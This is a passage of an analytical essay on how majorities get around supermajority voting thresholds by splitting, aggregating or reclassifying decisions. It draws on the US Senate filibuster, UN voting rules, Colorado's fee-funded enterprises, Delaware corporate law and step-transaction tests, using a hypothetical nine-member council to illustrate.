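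Most legislation still needs 60 Senate votes to end debate. In August 2026 President Trump pressed senators to drop that requirement so they could pass a voting bill, but the majority leader, John Thune, and most senators had no interest in doing so, according to AP's *Senators head for the exits without meeting Trump’s demands for voting bill* (2026). The bill's supporters planned instead to move the parts that might qualify into a budget package. Mesa (2026) notes in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that such packages can pass with 51 votes, within strict limits on what they contain.

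Democrats will face the same choice in January 2027, when they will hold 56 seats. Greene (2026) points out in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that this is four short of 60 but enough to override the rules. If all 100 senators vote, Democrats can lose five of their own and still have 51 votes. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, hasn't committed himself, but said on 1 December that discussions "will begin very soon", according to The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised*.

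### Self-government and its price

Defenders of these changes argue that a body must be able to govern its own procedure. The Congressional Research Service (2016) sets out their constitutional case. The US Constitution lets each chamber determine its own rules, and reformers read this to mean by majority vote. They argue that requiring a two-thirds vote to end debate on a change to Rule XXII prevents the rule from being amended and lets a past Senate bind every later one. Opponents reply that the Senate has already used its power by adopting rules, and that the Constitution doesn't specify what majority the Senate needs to adopt them.

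The objection is that if a simple majority can set the rule aside, the minority never had real protection. In 2005 the Congressional Research Service had already described new precedents as a way to circumvent the Senate's own procedures for changing its rules. In the council of nine, the four opponents thought they could block a project at 360, but they could do so only while at least one of the other five wanted to keep the limit.

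A supermajority rule can still give the minority some protection, even when a simple majority could change it. Senate majorities left the 60-vote rule for legislation in place in 2013, 2017 and 2025, and Republicans kept it again in 2026 despite heavy pressure from their own president. Senators who expect to be in the minority one day have a reason to keep the rule, like the council member who expects to lose some later votes. The rule therefore protects the minority from measures the majority wants only mildly, but much less from measures it wants badly, which may include the ones the minority fears most.

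A majority gives up less by making a narrow exception to a supermajority rule than by abolishing the rule, so it has less reason to hold back. In 2013, Senate Democrats lowered the threshold for ending debate on most nominations but left out the Supreme Court, where they had more to lose from the change. Four years later, Republicans held the majority and extended the lower threshold to Supreme Court nominations.

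The defence is strongest when a body changes a rule for future votes, and weakest when a majority changes it to pass a pending measure. A body could keep control of its procedure but delay any lower threshold until after the next election. Members would then vote on the change without knowing which side of later votes they would be on, which is roughly how Buchanan and Tullock thought people should choose voting rules.

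### Thresholds that protect themselves

The usual safeguard is a rule that a voting threshold can be changed only by the majority it requires. Section 242(b)(4) of Delaware's corporation law is one such rule. Shareholders can ordinarily amend a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, by a majority of the shares entitled to vote, once the board has approved the amendment. But if the certificate requires a larger vote for some action than the law does, shareholders need the same larger vote to alter or repeal that requirement. If a certificate requires 80% for a merger, for example, holders of 51% can't repeal the requirement first and then approve the merger.

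Hungary's constitution had no such provision. If changing the four-fifths clause had itself required a four-fifths vote, Fidesz would have needed 46 more votes to delete it.

If the council of nine's safeguard says only that it takes six votes to change the number of votes required, five members can still raise the limit to 400, because that leaves the number at six. The safeguard also has to cover the limit and the way the council calculates costs. It must cover itself too, or five members can repeal it, raise the limit and pass the project, all by 5–4. Delaware's section has a gap of this kind, since it covers requirements in the certificate but not those found only in a company's bylaws.

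A self-protecting threshold can also outlast the support for it. Delaware's section lets a bare majority of shares add an 80% requirement that only 80% can later remove. In the council of nine, five members could adopt a nine-vote rule for new taxes, and any one member could then block its repeal. Requiring the same large majority to adopt a threshold as to remove it prevents this, but also makes protection harder to introduce.

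### Who decides what kind of question it is

Even a well-protected threshold can fail if an easier vote decides whether it applies. Rule XXII was hard to amend, but 52 senators could decide what it meant. The United Nations has two ways of deciding whether a threshold applies, and they have opposite weaknesses.

Article 18 of the UN Charter requires General Assembly decisions on "important questions" to be made by two-thirds of the members present and voting. It lists several such questions, including the budget and the admission of new members. The Assembly can add categories by a simple majority, but it can't remove the listed ones without amending the Charter, which needs two-thirds of the members and the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

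The best-known dispute was over which government should represent China. In 1961 the Assembly decided that any change was an important question, which meant it needed a two-thirds majority. In 1970 a proposal to seat the communist government failed because it passed that year's vote by only 51–49. The next year, the Assembly voted 59–55 against requiring two-thirds to remove the Nationalist government, and then seated the communist one by 76–35. The final vote was just over two-thirds anyway, but supporters of the change couldn't be sure it would be when they voted on the threshold.

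So a simple majority could make the change harder for ten years and then make it easier again. The Assembly's power to add categories does not protect a minority from a majority that wants both the measure and the lower threshold. It can also leave a later majority bound by a requirement that never had two-thirds support, until that majority votes to drop it.

The same power can block a measure by taking away an easier procedure. In January 2026, five Republican senators helped Democrats advance a resolution to stop further US military action in Venezuela. The War Powers Act gave the resolution a protected route to a vote. Republican leaders then argued that it no longer qualified for that route because there were no ongoing hostilities, the news site NOTUS reports. The Senate agreed 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Reuters' *US Senate narrowly blocks effort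 to rein in Trump's Venezuela war powers* (2026). Senators never held a final vote on the resolution.

In the Security Council, permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones. In 1945 four of the future permanent members declared that the veto would also apply to the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could then use a "double veto", first to stop the council from treating a proposal as procedural and then to defeat the proposal. The Soviet Union did this in 1948 to block a subcommittee on the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia.

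The council has sometimes avoided the double veto by relying on its president. In 1950 Nationalist China voted against treating an invitation to the communist government as procedural. The British president ruled that it was procedural anyway, and no member voted to overturn him. The ruling prevented one state from blocking the invitation, but it also let the president decide when a veto counted.

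These arrangements would fail differently in the council of nine if members disagreed about whether a project really cost more than 100:

| Who decides whether the project is over the limit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Any five members | The five who want the project can say it is under the limit and pass it |
| Six members must agree that it is under the limit | Four opponents can subject a small project to the six-vote rule and block it |
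| The chair, unless six members overrule him | Five supporters can pass a large project if the chair agrees with them |

The last arrangement resembles Intelsat's, where overturning the chairman's ruling required a two-thirds majority. This arrangement can also block a small project, because five supporters don't have enough votes to overrule a chair who says the project is over the limit.

All three failures can occur only when members can dispute which rule applies. They can argue almost indefinitely about whether a question is "important" or "procedural", but they have less room to argue about whether a signed contract is for more than 100. Where disputes are still possible, the better arrangement depends on which mistake would do more harm. If a wrongly approved project does lasting harm, it makes sense to apply the harder rule to doubtful cases. If most disputes concern routine business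 that can't wait, letting four members block it may do more damage than occasionally approving a project with five votes when it needed more.

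## Adding the parts together

Even when nobody disputes what a contract costs, the council of nine can still pass a project costing 360 by splitting it into four contracts of 90. An aggregation rule can stop this by counting the contracts together. Whoever writes the rule has to choose what to add, whose decisions to include, how far back to look, and what happens once the total reaches the limit.

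### How much time a look-back window buys

Suppose the council adds up everything it has approved for a project in the past 12 months (the look-back window). The five supporters pass the first part at 90. A second part within 12 months would bring the total to 180 and need six votes, so they wait. After 12 months the first part drops out of the count, and the second passes 5–4. By waiting each time, they pass the fourth part three years after the first, and the total never reaches 100.

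With a limit L and a window W, a project of size S takes at least

W × ⌊S/L⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. This gives the shortest time in which five members can pass a project:

| Rule | Project at 160 | Project at 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100, 12-month window | 1 year | 3 years |
| Limit of 100, 24-month window | 2 years | 6 years |
| Limit of 50, 12-month window | 3 years | 7 years |
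| Limit of 100, lifetime total | Never | Never |

Halving the limit delays both projects more than doubling the window does, but it also requires six votes for a single purchase at 60. A longer window affects only projects with more than one funding request.

With a three-year window for adding parts together, a proposer who splits a decision to avoid the rule has to wait as well as do extra paperwork for each contract, and the supporters have to keep their majority for three years. The window is therefore most effective against urgent projects and short-lived majorities, and does little to stop a patient proposer with a safe majority.

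The window also has to move with each decision. If the council starts a new count every January, the supporters can pass one part on 31 December and the next on 1 January. They can then finish the project in two years and a day.

A lifetime total stops the project at the second part, which brings the total to 180 and fails with five votes. But the council can't apply a lifetime total to all its spending, because once that total reached 100, every later purchase would need six votes. It has to keep a separate total for each project. Even then, if a footbridge cost 95, painting it fifteen years later for 5 would bring the total to 100, and four members could block the painting.

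### Which decisions to count

A rule that adds together unrelated decisions penalises members who never split anything. If the council counts all spending on parks, two playgrounds at 80 in different districts come to 160, and the second playground needs six votes. But if the council counts only contracts for the same kind of work, a proposer can divide a road into paving, drainage and lighting to avoid the six-vote requirement.

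The council also has to decide whose approvals count toward the total. If its roads and parks committees keep separate totals, each can spend 90 on the same avenue. The US takeover described earlier, which avoided a shareholder vote by using two share issues, raises the same problem. The two issues went to different people, so a rule that counted shares by recipient would not add them together.

A rule that adds only the values of contracts already approved leaves another gap. Two contracts at 90 that are voted on at the same time both avoid the stricter approval requirement, because neither was approved before the other.

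EU merger law adds deals together based on who the parties are, which avoids most questions about purpose. Mergers between companies with large enough turnovers need the European Commission's approval. Global Legal Post's *European Union* explains that Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation counts two or more deals between the same two parties within two years as one when calculating turnover. If a company sells a rival half its business and then the other half 18 months later, the two sales count as one.

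This rule doesn't connect the deals if the rival waits 25 months or buys the second business from a different owner, though the Commission may still treat interdependent steps as one merger. The rule is easy to apply because it depends only on the names of the buyer and seller and the dates of the two deals. But a company can grow by buying many small competitors from separate owners without triggering it.

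### What happens when the total reaches the limit

The mildest option is to apply the higher threshold only to the part that brings the total to or above the limit. An agenda setter can then gain by choosing the order. Suppose the limit is 100 and the higher threshold is six of nine votes. A harbour plan includes a car park at 40 and an office at 50, each with five supporters, and a sea wall at 60 that all nine members want. If the car park and the office come first, both pass 5–4, and the sea wall then passes unanimously, taking the total from 90 to 150. If the sea wall comes first, the car park and the office both fail, because either one would bring the total to at least 100 and neither has six votes.

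This option also gives limited protection when a project is worthless until it is finished. As with the half-built bridge, opponents may vote for the second part once the council has paid for the first. A proposer can spend almost 100 before the higher threshold applies, so opponents can rely on this option only if the whole project would cost them at least 100 more than it is worth to them.

The stricter option is to reopen the earlier parts. Once the harbour total reached 150, the car park and the office would each need six votes as well, and both would fail. This would remove the advantage of putting them first, unless building had already started, because cancelling the contract wouldn't recover the money already spent.

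Reopening also makes small approvals less certain. A builder may charge more for a contract that the council might cancel later. If members decide that a bench at 10 belongs to a playground they approved at 95, the playground loses its approval too. The threat of reopening is probably more useful than reopening itself, because it gives a proposer who plans four parts a reason to bring the whole project to one vote.

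### Colorado's fee-funded enterprises

In Colorado, large new fees can require the consent of the voters as well as the legislature. The Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR), which voters added to the state constitution in 1992, requires a public vote on tax increases and limits how much revenue the state can keep. But it exempts "enterprises", government-owned businesses that can issue their own bonds and get less than 10% of their revenue from state and local grants. Legislators can therefore set up an enterprise and pay for a programme with fees instead of taxes. Enterprise revenue grew from $742 million in 1993–94 to $23.3 billion in 2022–23, according to *State Government Enterprises* (Ramey, 2024).

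In November 2020 voters narrowed the exemption by approving Proposition 117 with about 53% of the vote (Ballotpedia, *Colorado Proposition 117*). An enterprise created after 1 January 2021 can't collect more than $100 million in fees and surcharges in its first five fiscal years unless voters approve it at a statewide election. If it reaches $100 million without their approval, it has to stop collecting (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 24-77-108*).

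To keep legislators from dividing one large enterprise into several small ones, the law adds together the revenue of enterprises "serving primarily the same purpose" if they were created at the same time or within the preceding five years. Enterprises meet that description when they provide the same services in the same geographic area.

| Choice | EU merger rule | Proposition 117 |
|---|---|---|
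| What to add | Turnover | Fees and surcharges |
| Whose decisions | Deals between the same two parties | State enterprises with primarily the same purpose |
| Period | Two years | Enterprises created together or within five years, and their first five years of revenue |
| What follows | The deals count as one in the turnover test | Fees stop unless voters approve |

In 2021 the legislature passed a transport law, Senate Bill 21-260, that created four enterprises and expanded an existing one for bridges. It also introduced a fee of 27 cents on retail deliveries. Customers pay a single charge, but the law divides it among the enterprises and two state funds. Legislative Council Staff's *Revised Fiscal Note* (2021), which non-partisan staff wrote while the bill was still before the legislature, gives the forecasts for the new enterprises:

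| New enterprise | What it supports | Share of the delivery fee | Revenue forecast, 2022–23 and 2023–24 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Access | Electric vehicles and charging in local communities | 6.9 cents | $41.1 million |
| Clean Fleet | Electric vehicles in company and government fleets | 5.3 cents | $36.9 million |
| Clean Transit | Electric public transport | 3.0 cents | $17.8 million |
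| Air Pollution Mitigation | Less traffic and pollution in areas with high ozone | 0.7 cents | $20.3 million |
| Total | | 15.9 cents | $116.1 million |

The four enterprises together would pass $100 million in their second year of collecting fees, but the staff expected none of them to reach it alone in five years. If revenue had stayed at the 2023–24 level for two more years, the largest enterprise would have collected $84.5 million and all four about $240 million. The staff also assumed that if an enterprise neared the limit, its board would set fees low enough to stay under it, much as buyers keep contracts just below a procurement limit.

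*Growth in Colorado Enterprise Revenue*, from the Common Sense Institute, a think tank critical of the fees, argues that legislators avoided a public vote by spreading the increases over several funds and four new enterprises. It puts the law's fee revenue at $200 million for 2023–24. That figure overstates the revenue legislators kept from a public vote by dividing the enterprises, since more than half of it was due to go to funds that TABOR still limits, and another $33 million to the existing bridge enterprise. But the four new enterprises together were still large enough to need a vote.

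### The case against the transport law

The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity sued in April 2022, arguing that the condition about purpose applied only to enterprises from the preceding five years. On that reading, the state had to add together all enterprises created at the same time, whatever their purpose, so the transport law needed a vote.

An appeals court rejected this on 1 May 2025. Grove (2025), in *Americans for Prosperity v. State of Colorado*, reasoned that the condition describes the enterprises, regardless of when the legislature created them, and that the official voter guide explained it that way in 2020. The group offered testimony from Michael Fields, whom it called the measure's main drafter, about what he had meant, but Grove held that a drafter's intention doesn't count if the text doesn't express it. The ballot question, in the Colorado Secretary of State's *2020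 Nov 3 General*, also limited the combined total to enterprises that "serve primarily the same purpose".

The group's reading would have worked badly as a general rule. Legislators could have avoided it by creating the enterprises in separate bills a month apart, as long as their purposes differed. It would also have required the state to count two unrelated enterprises together if one bill had created both.

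The court never had to decide whether the enterprises served different purposes, because the group didn't dispute it. The group was also arguing that the law broke a constitutional rule limiting each bill to one subject, and different purposes helped that argument. Grove rejected that argument too, because all the enterprises concerned the sustainability of the transport system. So the legislature could put them in one bill because they shared a subject, while still counting their revenue separately because their purposes differed. The two conclusions are consistent, but together they make it easy to pass a large programme by dividing it among small enterprises.

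The Independence Institute's *Split Decision* (2025) blames the drafting of Proposition 117 for letting legislators define each enterprise's purpose narrowly. It also criticises the court for finding the purposes different, though the opinion treats that as undisputed. A later challenger could still contest this. Three of the four enterprises support electric vehicles, so they look like parts of one plan. But the definition requires "the same services", and grants for city buses and grants for delivery vans may not meet that requirement.

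The Colorado Supreme Court (2025) declined to review the case on 29 September, so the ruling stands. It left open whether Proposition 117, as an ordinary statute, can bind the legislature. If it can't, legislators could create a large enterprise without a statewide vote by passing a later law that says so.

Campaigners have tried to strengthen the rule. The Colorado Secretary of State's *2025-2026 #24* (2025) contains a proposal from February 2025 to write voter approval of large enterprises into the constitution. In March 2026, the state Supreme Court blocked a different initiative that would have required votes on a wider range of fees. Colorado Politics (2026) reported that the justices found the initiative's new definition of "fee" to be a second subject.

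By July 2025, legislators had created ten enterprises since Proposition 117 and sent none of them to voters, according to the Common Sense Institute (2025). The ten collected $91 million in 2024, most of it from the transport law. These figures don't show that legislators split a plan each time. Ramey's list of recent enterprises includes a suicide-prevention hotline and a programme to plug abandoned oil and gas wells, and a sensible rule would not add those two together.

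Most of the money comes from enterprises that Proposition 117 never covered. Enterprises brought in $28.2 billion in 2025, more than $20 billion of it from higher education, a healthcare enterprise and unemployment insurance, according to Colorado Politics' *Atop taxes, here’s how much each Colorado resident pays in fees* (2026). All three are older than the measure. The limit also covers only an enterprise's first five fiscal years, which ended in June 2026 for the four transport enterprises. A better definition of "purpose" might have sent the 2021 law to voters, but it would have done little to slow overall fee growth.

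### What the council would need to know

Adding decisions together requires a record of them. With a 12-month window, the council's clerk needs only the past year's minutes. A lifetime total requires records that are kept after the members who voted have left and that show which project each contract belonged to.

The parts also need a common unit of measurement. Money is hard to use as that unit when the council pays for one part in cash, gives land for another and guarantees a loan for a third. Over long periods, the council also has to adjust for inflation. If prices rise by 5% a year, a limit fixed at 100 is worth only about 61 after ten years. Outside public spending, the unit may be a physical quantity, such as the number of operations used to train an AI model.

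The clerk must also be able to tell when two names belong to the same party. If the council adds up contracts by supplier, an owner with two companies can win 90 through each. Czech companies could once issue anonymous shares, which would have made such links almost impossible to find. Proposers and suppliers have to disclose their connections, and the council needs a penalty for hiding them, such as cancelling the contract. Otherwise it can only guess from dates and amounts, as researchers looking for split contracts in Colombia had to.

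Colorado had all of this information for its transport law. A single public bill named the enterprises, the state owned them all, and the legislature's staff had forecast their revenue in dollars. The state still didn't have to add up the four totals, because nobody in the case disputed that the enterprises had different purposes.

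## Tests for whether several steps are one decision

Adding up amounts could not show whether Colorado's four enterprises belonged together. Often there are no amounts to add, as when a plan consists of a contract, a zoning change and a new post at the town hall. In such cases, someone has to judge whether the steps are one decision. The answer may depend on whether that person looks at what the proposer has promised, what he planned, or what each step is worth without the others.

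Two projects in the council of nine show the differences. One is the bridge in two stages at 90 each, where half a bridge is worth nothing. The other is a pilot in which the council runs electric buses on one route for 80, then votes a year later on whether to spend another 80 extending them to the rest of the town. Each project costs more than 100 in total, so either would need six votes as a single decision. A good test would treat the two stages of the bridge as one decision, but the pilot and its extension as two.

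### Promises, dependence and plans

American courts developed the step-transaction doctrine mainly in tax cases. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the US Tax Court's example of a taxpayer who wants to get from A to D and stops at B and C only because the detour lowers his tax. A court can ignore the stops and tax him as if he had gone directly. *Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company, N.A. v. Liberty Media Corporation* (Holland, 2011), a Delaware Supreme Court ruling on a bond dispute, sets out three tests for when to ignore intermediate steps.

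Under the binding-commitment test, steps count as one decision only if somebody was legally bound to take the later steps when the first began. The council can escape this test by not signing a contract for the second half of the bridge, even if everyone knows that the second half is coming. Most courts consider the test far too rigid, according to an article in California Tax Lawyer (2002), and the Tax Court thought that insisting on it would leave the whole doctrine without practical effect. The test's one advantage is that a proposer can tell in advance how it will apply.

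Under the interdependence test, steps count as one if the first would have been fruitless without the rest. Building half a bridge is a clear example. The pilot is a separate decision, because the buses carry passengers whether or not the council extends the service. Chiechi considered a similar arrangement in *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*. Landowners had given a conservation group options to buy three parcels of land below market value, and the tax authorities argued that the sales were interdependent. The court treated the sales separately because the group could use any one option without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided. Extending the bus service depends on next year's results, much as the group's purchases depended on future funding.

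Under the end-result test, steps count as one decision if somebody planned them from the outset as parts of a single transaction. The two halves of the bridge therefore count as one decision if the opponents can show that there was such a plan. The pilot and the later extension of the buses count as one if the proposer meant to extend them whatever happened on the trial route, but not if a bad year would have changed his mind.

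The end-result test also covers plans whose parts are useful separately, which the other two tests miss. When the five supporters split a road at 360 into four stretches of 90, only the plan connects the stretches, because each one carries traffic by itself and no contract binds the council to build the next.

### Independent usefulness

US environmental law has a test similar to the interdependence test but stricter. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must prepare a detailed study before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that divides a highway into short sections may find no significant effect in any of them. To prevent this, courts ask whether each section has "independent utility". Federal highway regulations defined this to mean that the section would be usable and a reasonable expenditure even if nobody built anything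 else in the area.

In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court applied the same idea to a logging road in Idaho. The US Forest Service had studied the road's effects separately from those of the timber sales. Loggers couldn't reach the timber without the road, and the Forest Service wouldn't have built the road without the timber, so the court required the agency to study the effects of the road and the sales together.

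The words "reasonable expenditure" matter because a step can have some use on its own without being worth its cost. Suppose people could fish from the first half of the council's bridge, and the town valued this at 10. A proposer might then argue that the first half passes the interdependence test because it is not entirely fruitless. It would still fail the test of independent usefulness, because nobody would spend 90 on a fishing pier worth 10.

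A strict reading of the same wording can wrongly flag an honest pilot. Suppose the trial costs 80 and provides bus services worth 60, so it loses 20 by itself. The council also learns from it whether the extension, which costs another 80, would be worth 140 or 40. Beforehand, the two are equally likely. If the extension is worth 140, the council goes ahead and gains 60, and if it is worth 40, the council stops. The chance to extend is therefore worth 30 on average, which is more than the 20 the trial loses, so the trial is worth running. Whoever applies the test should count what the council learns as part of the trial's value, as long as the results could really change the second vote.

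The legal basis for this test weakened in 2025. In April, the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its general regulations, which had required agencies to study connected actions together. In May, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the agency reviewing an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah didn't have to study the extra drilling and refining the railway might bring. The Court also told courts to defer to agencies on whether to consider other projects that are separate in time or place.

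The test probably still applies in the clearest cases, because courts were rejecting studies that split a highway into parts before the withdrawn regulations existed, and the Utah case concerned other companies' projects, not parts of the railway itself. But an agency with a plausible reason for the limits it set on its study is now much more likely to win.

### The two Swiss rules

Many Swiss cantons and municipalities hold referendums on spending above a certain amount. Swiss law forbids their governments from splitting a project into smaller credits to avoid a vote. Officials have to add the credits together if the parts depend on one another or are so closely connected that deciding them separately would make no sense. They can still build in stages if the first stage is useful by itself and voters remain free to refuse the next. A separate rule forbids combining matters that don't belong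 together.

The other rule is unity of subject matter. A ballot question may contain several provisions only if they have a real connection, because a voter who likes one and dislikes another cannot express this with one yes or no. Parliament must invalidate all or part of a popular initiative that breaks the rule. In 1995 it threw out an initiative that combined cuts in military spending with more money for peace policy.

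Unity of subject matter determines which parts may share a vote, but not which parts must. It is therefore no help against splitting, as the last row of this table shows:

| Test | Two half-bridges | Pilot and expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Separate, unless a contract covers both | Separate |
| Mutual interdependence | One decision | Separate |
| End result | One decision, if opponents can show the plan | Separate, unless the proposer had already settled on expansion |
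| Independent usefulness | One decision | Separate, if the trial and its lessons are worth the cost |
| Swiss rule against dividing spending | One decision | Separate, while voters can still refuse the expansion |
| Swiss unity of subject matter | May share a vote | May share a vote |

### Delaware's opposing view

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, starts from the opposite presumption. Under its doctrine of independent legal significance, a step is valid if it meets the requirements of the section of company law that authorises it, even if another section sets stricter requirements for the same result. In *Orzeck v. Englehart* (1963), the state's Supreme Court gave the example of a company that couldn't cancel unpaid dividends on its preferred shares by amending its charter but could do so through a merger.

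The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, benefited from this doctrine in 2024. Its charter required two-thirds of the voting power to amend certain articles. The board wanted to turn the company into a Nevada corporation, whose new charter would conflict with some of those articles. It proposed to do this through a "conversion", which requires only a majority under Delaware law. The chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49% of the votes, so the proposal needed just over 1 percentage point more to pass, instead of nearly 18.

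A shareholder sued and lost. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, Fioravanti (2024) held that the two-thirds rule covered charter amendments but not conversions. The shareholder had badly damaged his case by conceding that the company could have avoided the rule with a merger. McCarter & English's *Chancery Holds Proposed Conversion From Delaware Corporation to Nevada Corporation Requires Only* notes the court's advice that people who want a supermajority rule to cover other routes should say so in "clear, express language". The shareholder didn't appeal, and the company moved to Nevada, according to the law firm Morris James.

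If the council of nine followed this doctrine, the half-bridges and the pilot would count as separate decisions. Each would have passed under the rule for projects below 100, and nobody could object that the total exceeded 100.

The case for the doctrine is that people can look up the threshold for a step and rely on it, without guessing whether a judge will later connect that step to something else. Those who want wider protection can put it in writing, but they have to foresee every route around their rule, including some that don't yet exist. For example, until 2022 a Delaware conversion needed the consent of every share, even those without a vote, so nobody drafting a charter in 2016 had any reason to mention conversions.

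Delaware's legislature addressed part of this problem in 2022. When it lowered the requirement for conversions to a majority, it provided that any restriction on mergers in an older charter would apply to conversions too. This didn't help The Trade Desk's shareholders, because their two-thirds rule applied to amendments, not mergers. Courts can still review whether directors acted fairly, and the shareholder kept that claim open. Other states may not share Delaware's approach. California's courts haven't adopted the doctrine, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *You Won't Find This "Bedrock" Delaware Doctrine In California Case Law*.

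### Sharon Steel and Liberty Media

A rule can also call for steps to be considered together, as many bond contracts do. These contracts usually let a company pass its debt to another company only if that company acquires all or substantially all of the first company's assets. Otherwise, a company that disposes of its assets has to repay the bonds.

In March 1979 the shareholders of UV Industries approved a plan to sell off the whole company within 12 months. UV sold an electrical business that had earned 81% of its operating profits, then most of its oil and gas properties. In November it sold the rest, which included a brass company, some mines and $322 million in cash or its equivalent, to Sharon Steel for $518 million. Sharon argued that it had bought everything UV owned and could therefore take over UV's bonds, which paid low interest for the time. Splitting a sale usually makes each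 part look small, but Sharon's argument used the split to treat the last part as a sale of the whole company.

Winter (1982), in *Sharon Steel Corporation v. the Chase Manhattan Bank, N.A*, compared Sharon's purchase with what UV had owned when its shareholders approved the plan. On that basis Sharon had bought only 51% of the assets, and UV had to repay the bonds. Winter treated the sales as one because they belonged to a plan of liquidation. He didn't require a binding commitment to each sale, since UV had found a buyer for only one of the businesses when the plan began. A company that sells a division in the normal course of business expects to be stronger afterwards, but one that is closing down may put lenders at risk by selling quickly and cheaply and breaking up profitable combinations.

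Liberty Media, a US media company, got rid of its assets much more slowly. It handed businesses to its shareholders in three separate transactions and in 2010 proposed a fourth:

| Business | Year completed | Share of Liberty's assets in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| International cable television | 2004 | 19% |
| Stake in Discovery | 2005 | 10% |
| Satellite television and other businesses | 2009 | 23% |
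| Film, sport and radio businesses | Proposed in 2010 | 15% |
| Total | | 67% |

Nobody claimed that the fourth transaction alone amounted to substantially all of Liberty's assets, but a bondholder argued that all four were part of a "disaggregation strategy". There was evidence for this. Liberty's letter to shareholders for 2004 had described distributing businesses to them as a new strategy, and its chairman, John Malone, had called the cable transaction "the first shoe to drop".

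The courts nevertheless found four separate decisions, each made for reasons that arose at the time. For example, the cable business needed more borrowing than Liberty wanted to take on, and Liberty's partners in Discovery had blocked its attempts to gain control or sell. The trial judge applied all three step-transaction tests and found that the transactions met none. Holland upheld the result based on *Sharon Steel* alone, and did not decide whether the three tests are part of New York law, which governed the bonds. Neither court had to decide whether 67% would have been enough.

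The bondholders' contract mentioned a "series of transactions", but Holland read this as referring to an integrated plan like UV's. Since at least 1965, lenders had been able to ask for a published model clause that required companies to consider each large disposal together with all earlier ones, but Liberty's contract didn't include it. With such a clause, the bondholders would have had to show that the disposals harmed them, but not that anyone had planned the series.

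### Intent or effect

UV's plan was easy to prove because its shareholders had voted on it. A proposer who wants to avoid a supermajority usually won't leave such clear evidence. He can keep the plan to himself and describe each step as a response to events, which may even be partly true. The Liberty case shows how hard it is to prove a plan even when executives talk publicly about a strategy.

There are also cases where the test should be effect rather than intent. Once the council has built half a bridge, the four members who opposed it are in the same position whether the proposer deceived them or honestly believed everyone knew about the second half. Testing for effect protects them either way, and nobody has to accuse a colleague of lying.

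But tests of effect can join steps that were divided for innocent reasons. A council may build a school in two stages because the money comes in two yearly grants, or because children need the old building until the new classrooms open. If the first stage isn't worth its cost alone, both stages need six votes. This is reasonable if the six-vote rule exists to protect members from large costs. It would be harsh as a punishment, so joining the steps shouldn't imply that anyone did something wrong.

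It makes sense for most bodies to consider effect first. If the first step would be largely wasted without the next, they should decide both together. They then need proof of a plan only for parts that are useful separately, such as the four stretches of road, and documents may supply it. A single engineering design or budget covering all four stretches is much better evidence than a guess about motives. If the steps involve quantities that can be added up, an aggregation rule with a look-back window may make even that proof unnecessary.

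### What joining costs

Joining steps too readily also creates problems. In February 2017 Swiss voters rejected a reform of company taxes, with 59.1% against. Parliament revised the reform and combined it with about two billion francs a year in extra funding for state pensions. The package passed in May 2019 with 66.4% in favor. Critics said it broke the principle of unity of subject matter, because people who wanted the pension money but not the tax reform could not vote on them separately. Since the tax reform had also changed, the pension funding may not explain all of the increase in support.

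Joining steps into one decision can also block things that nearly everyone wants. If the council must vote on ten road repairs as one plan, and four members strongly oppose one of them, they can hold up the other nine. Where several parties each have a veto, the whole package has to wait until the most reluctant one agrees.

Combining the steps into one decision can also prevent the council from learning from the first step. If it had to decide on the bus trial and the extension together, it would pay 160 for something worth 150 on average, so it should say no. If it decides in stages, the project gains 10 on average, because the council can stop after a bad year.

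Groups don't always benefit from a chance to learn, however. *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) models voters who can approve an irreversible project now or wait until they know more about how it will affect them. The option to wait never hurts an investor who decides alone, but it can leave a group worse off. Voters may put off good projects for too long, or approve a bad one early because they expect it to pass later anyway. The paper also describes a model by Strulovici that is closer to a pilot. In that model, voters learn only while they keep trying the risky option, and they give it up earlier than would be best for the group as a whole.

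Single-subject rules are the usual protection against bundling. More than forty US states have one for legislation, and many also apply one to ballot measures. These rules still allow bundling within a subject, and a subject can be broad enough to cover all of Colorado's transport law. But reading "subject" narrowly might force a council to vote separately on a bridge and the road that leads to it.

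Many plans fall between the two kinds of rule because their parts are connected closely enough to be voted on together, but not so closely that they must be. Whoever chooses whether to hold one vote or two can then decide the outcome, as happened in Brazil in 2016.

On 31 August 2016, the Brazilian Senate voted on whether to convict President Dilma Rousseff of breaking budget laws. Conviction needed two-thirds of the 81 senators, or 54. The constitution describes the penalty as loss of office "with disqualification" from public positions for eight years. Rousseff's allies asked for separate votes on the two parts, and Chief Justice Ricardo Lewandowski, who presided over the trial, agreed. The Senate removed her by 61 to 20. Only 42 senators then voted to disqualify her, with 36 against and three abstentions. She kept the right to hold office and ran unsuccessfully for the Senate in 2018.

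Both parts needed the same supermajority, so splitting the vote didn't avoid that requirement. It did defeat a penalty that might have passed in a single vote. If all 42 senators who voted to disqualify her also voted to remove her, another 19 voted for removal but not for disqualification. In a single vote on both, her accusers would have needed 12 of those 19. They might well have got them, since the alternative was to keep her as president, but she would have stayed in office if eight had refused.

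Critics of the division said the constitution joins removal and disqualification in one sentence. Defenders of the division could point to 1992, when President Fernando Collor resigned just before his trial ended and the Senate disqualified him anyway. That precedent makes it harder to argue that removal must always bring disqualification.

### Who may demand that steps be joined

In Brazil a minority asked for the division and the presiding judge granted it. A body that wants to prevent splitting has to decide who can ask for several steps to be treated as one decision, and who rules on that request.

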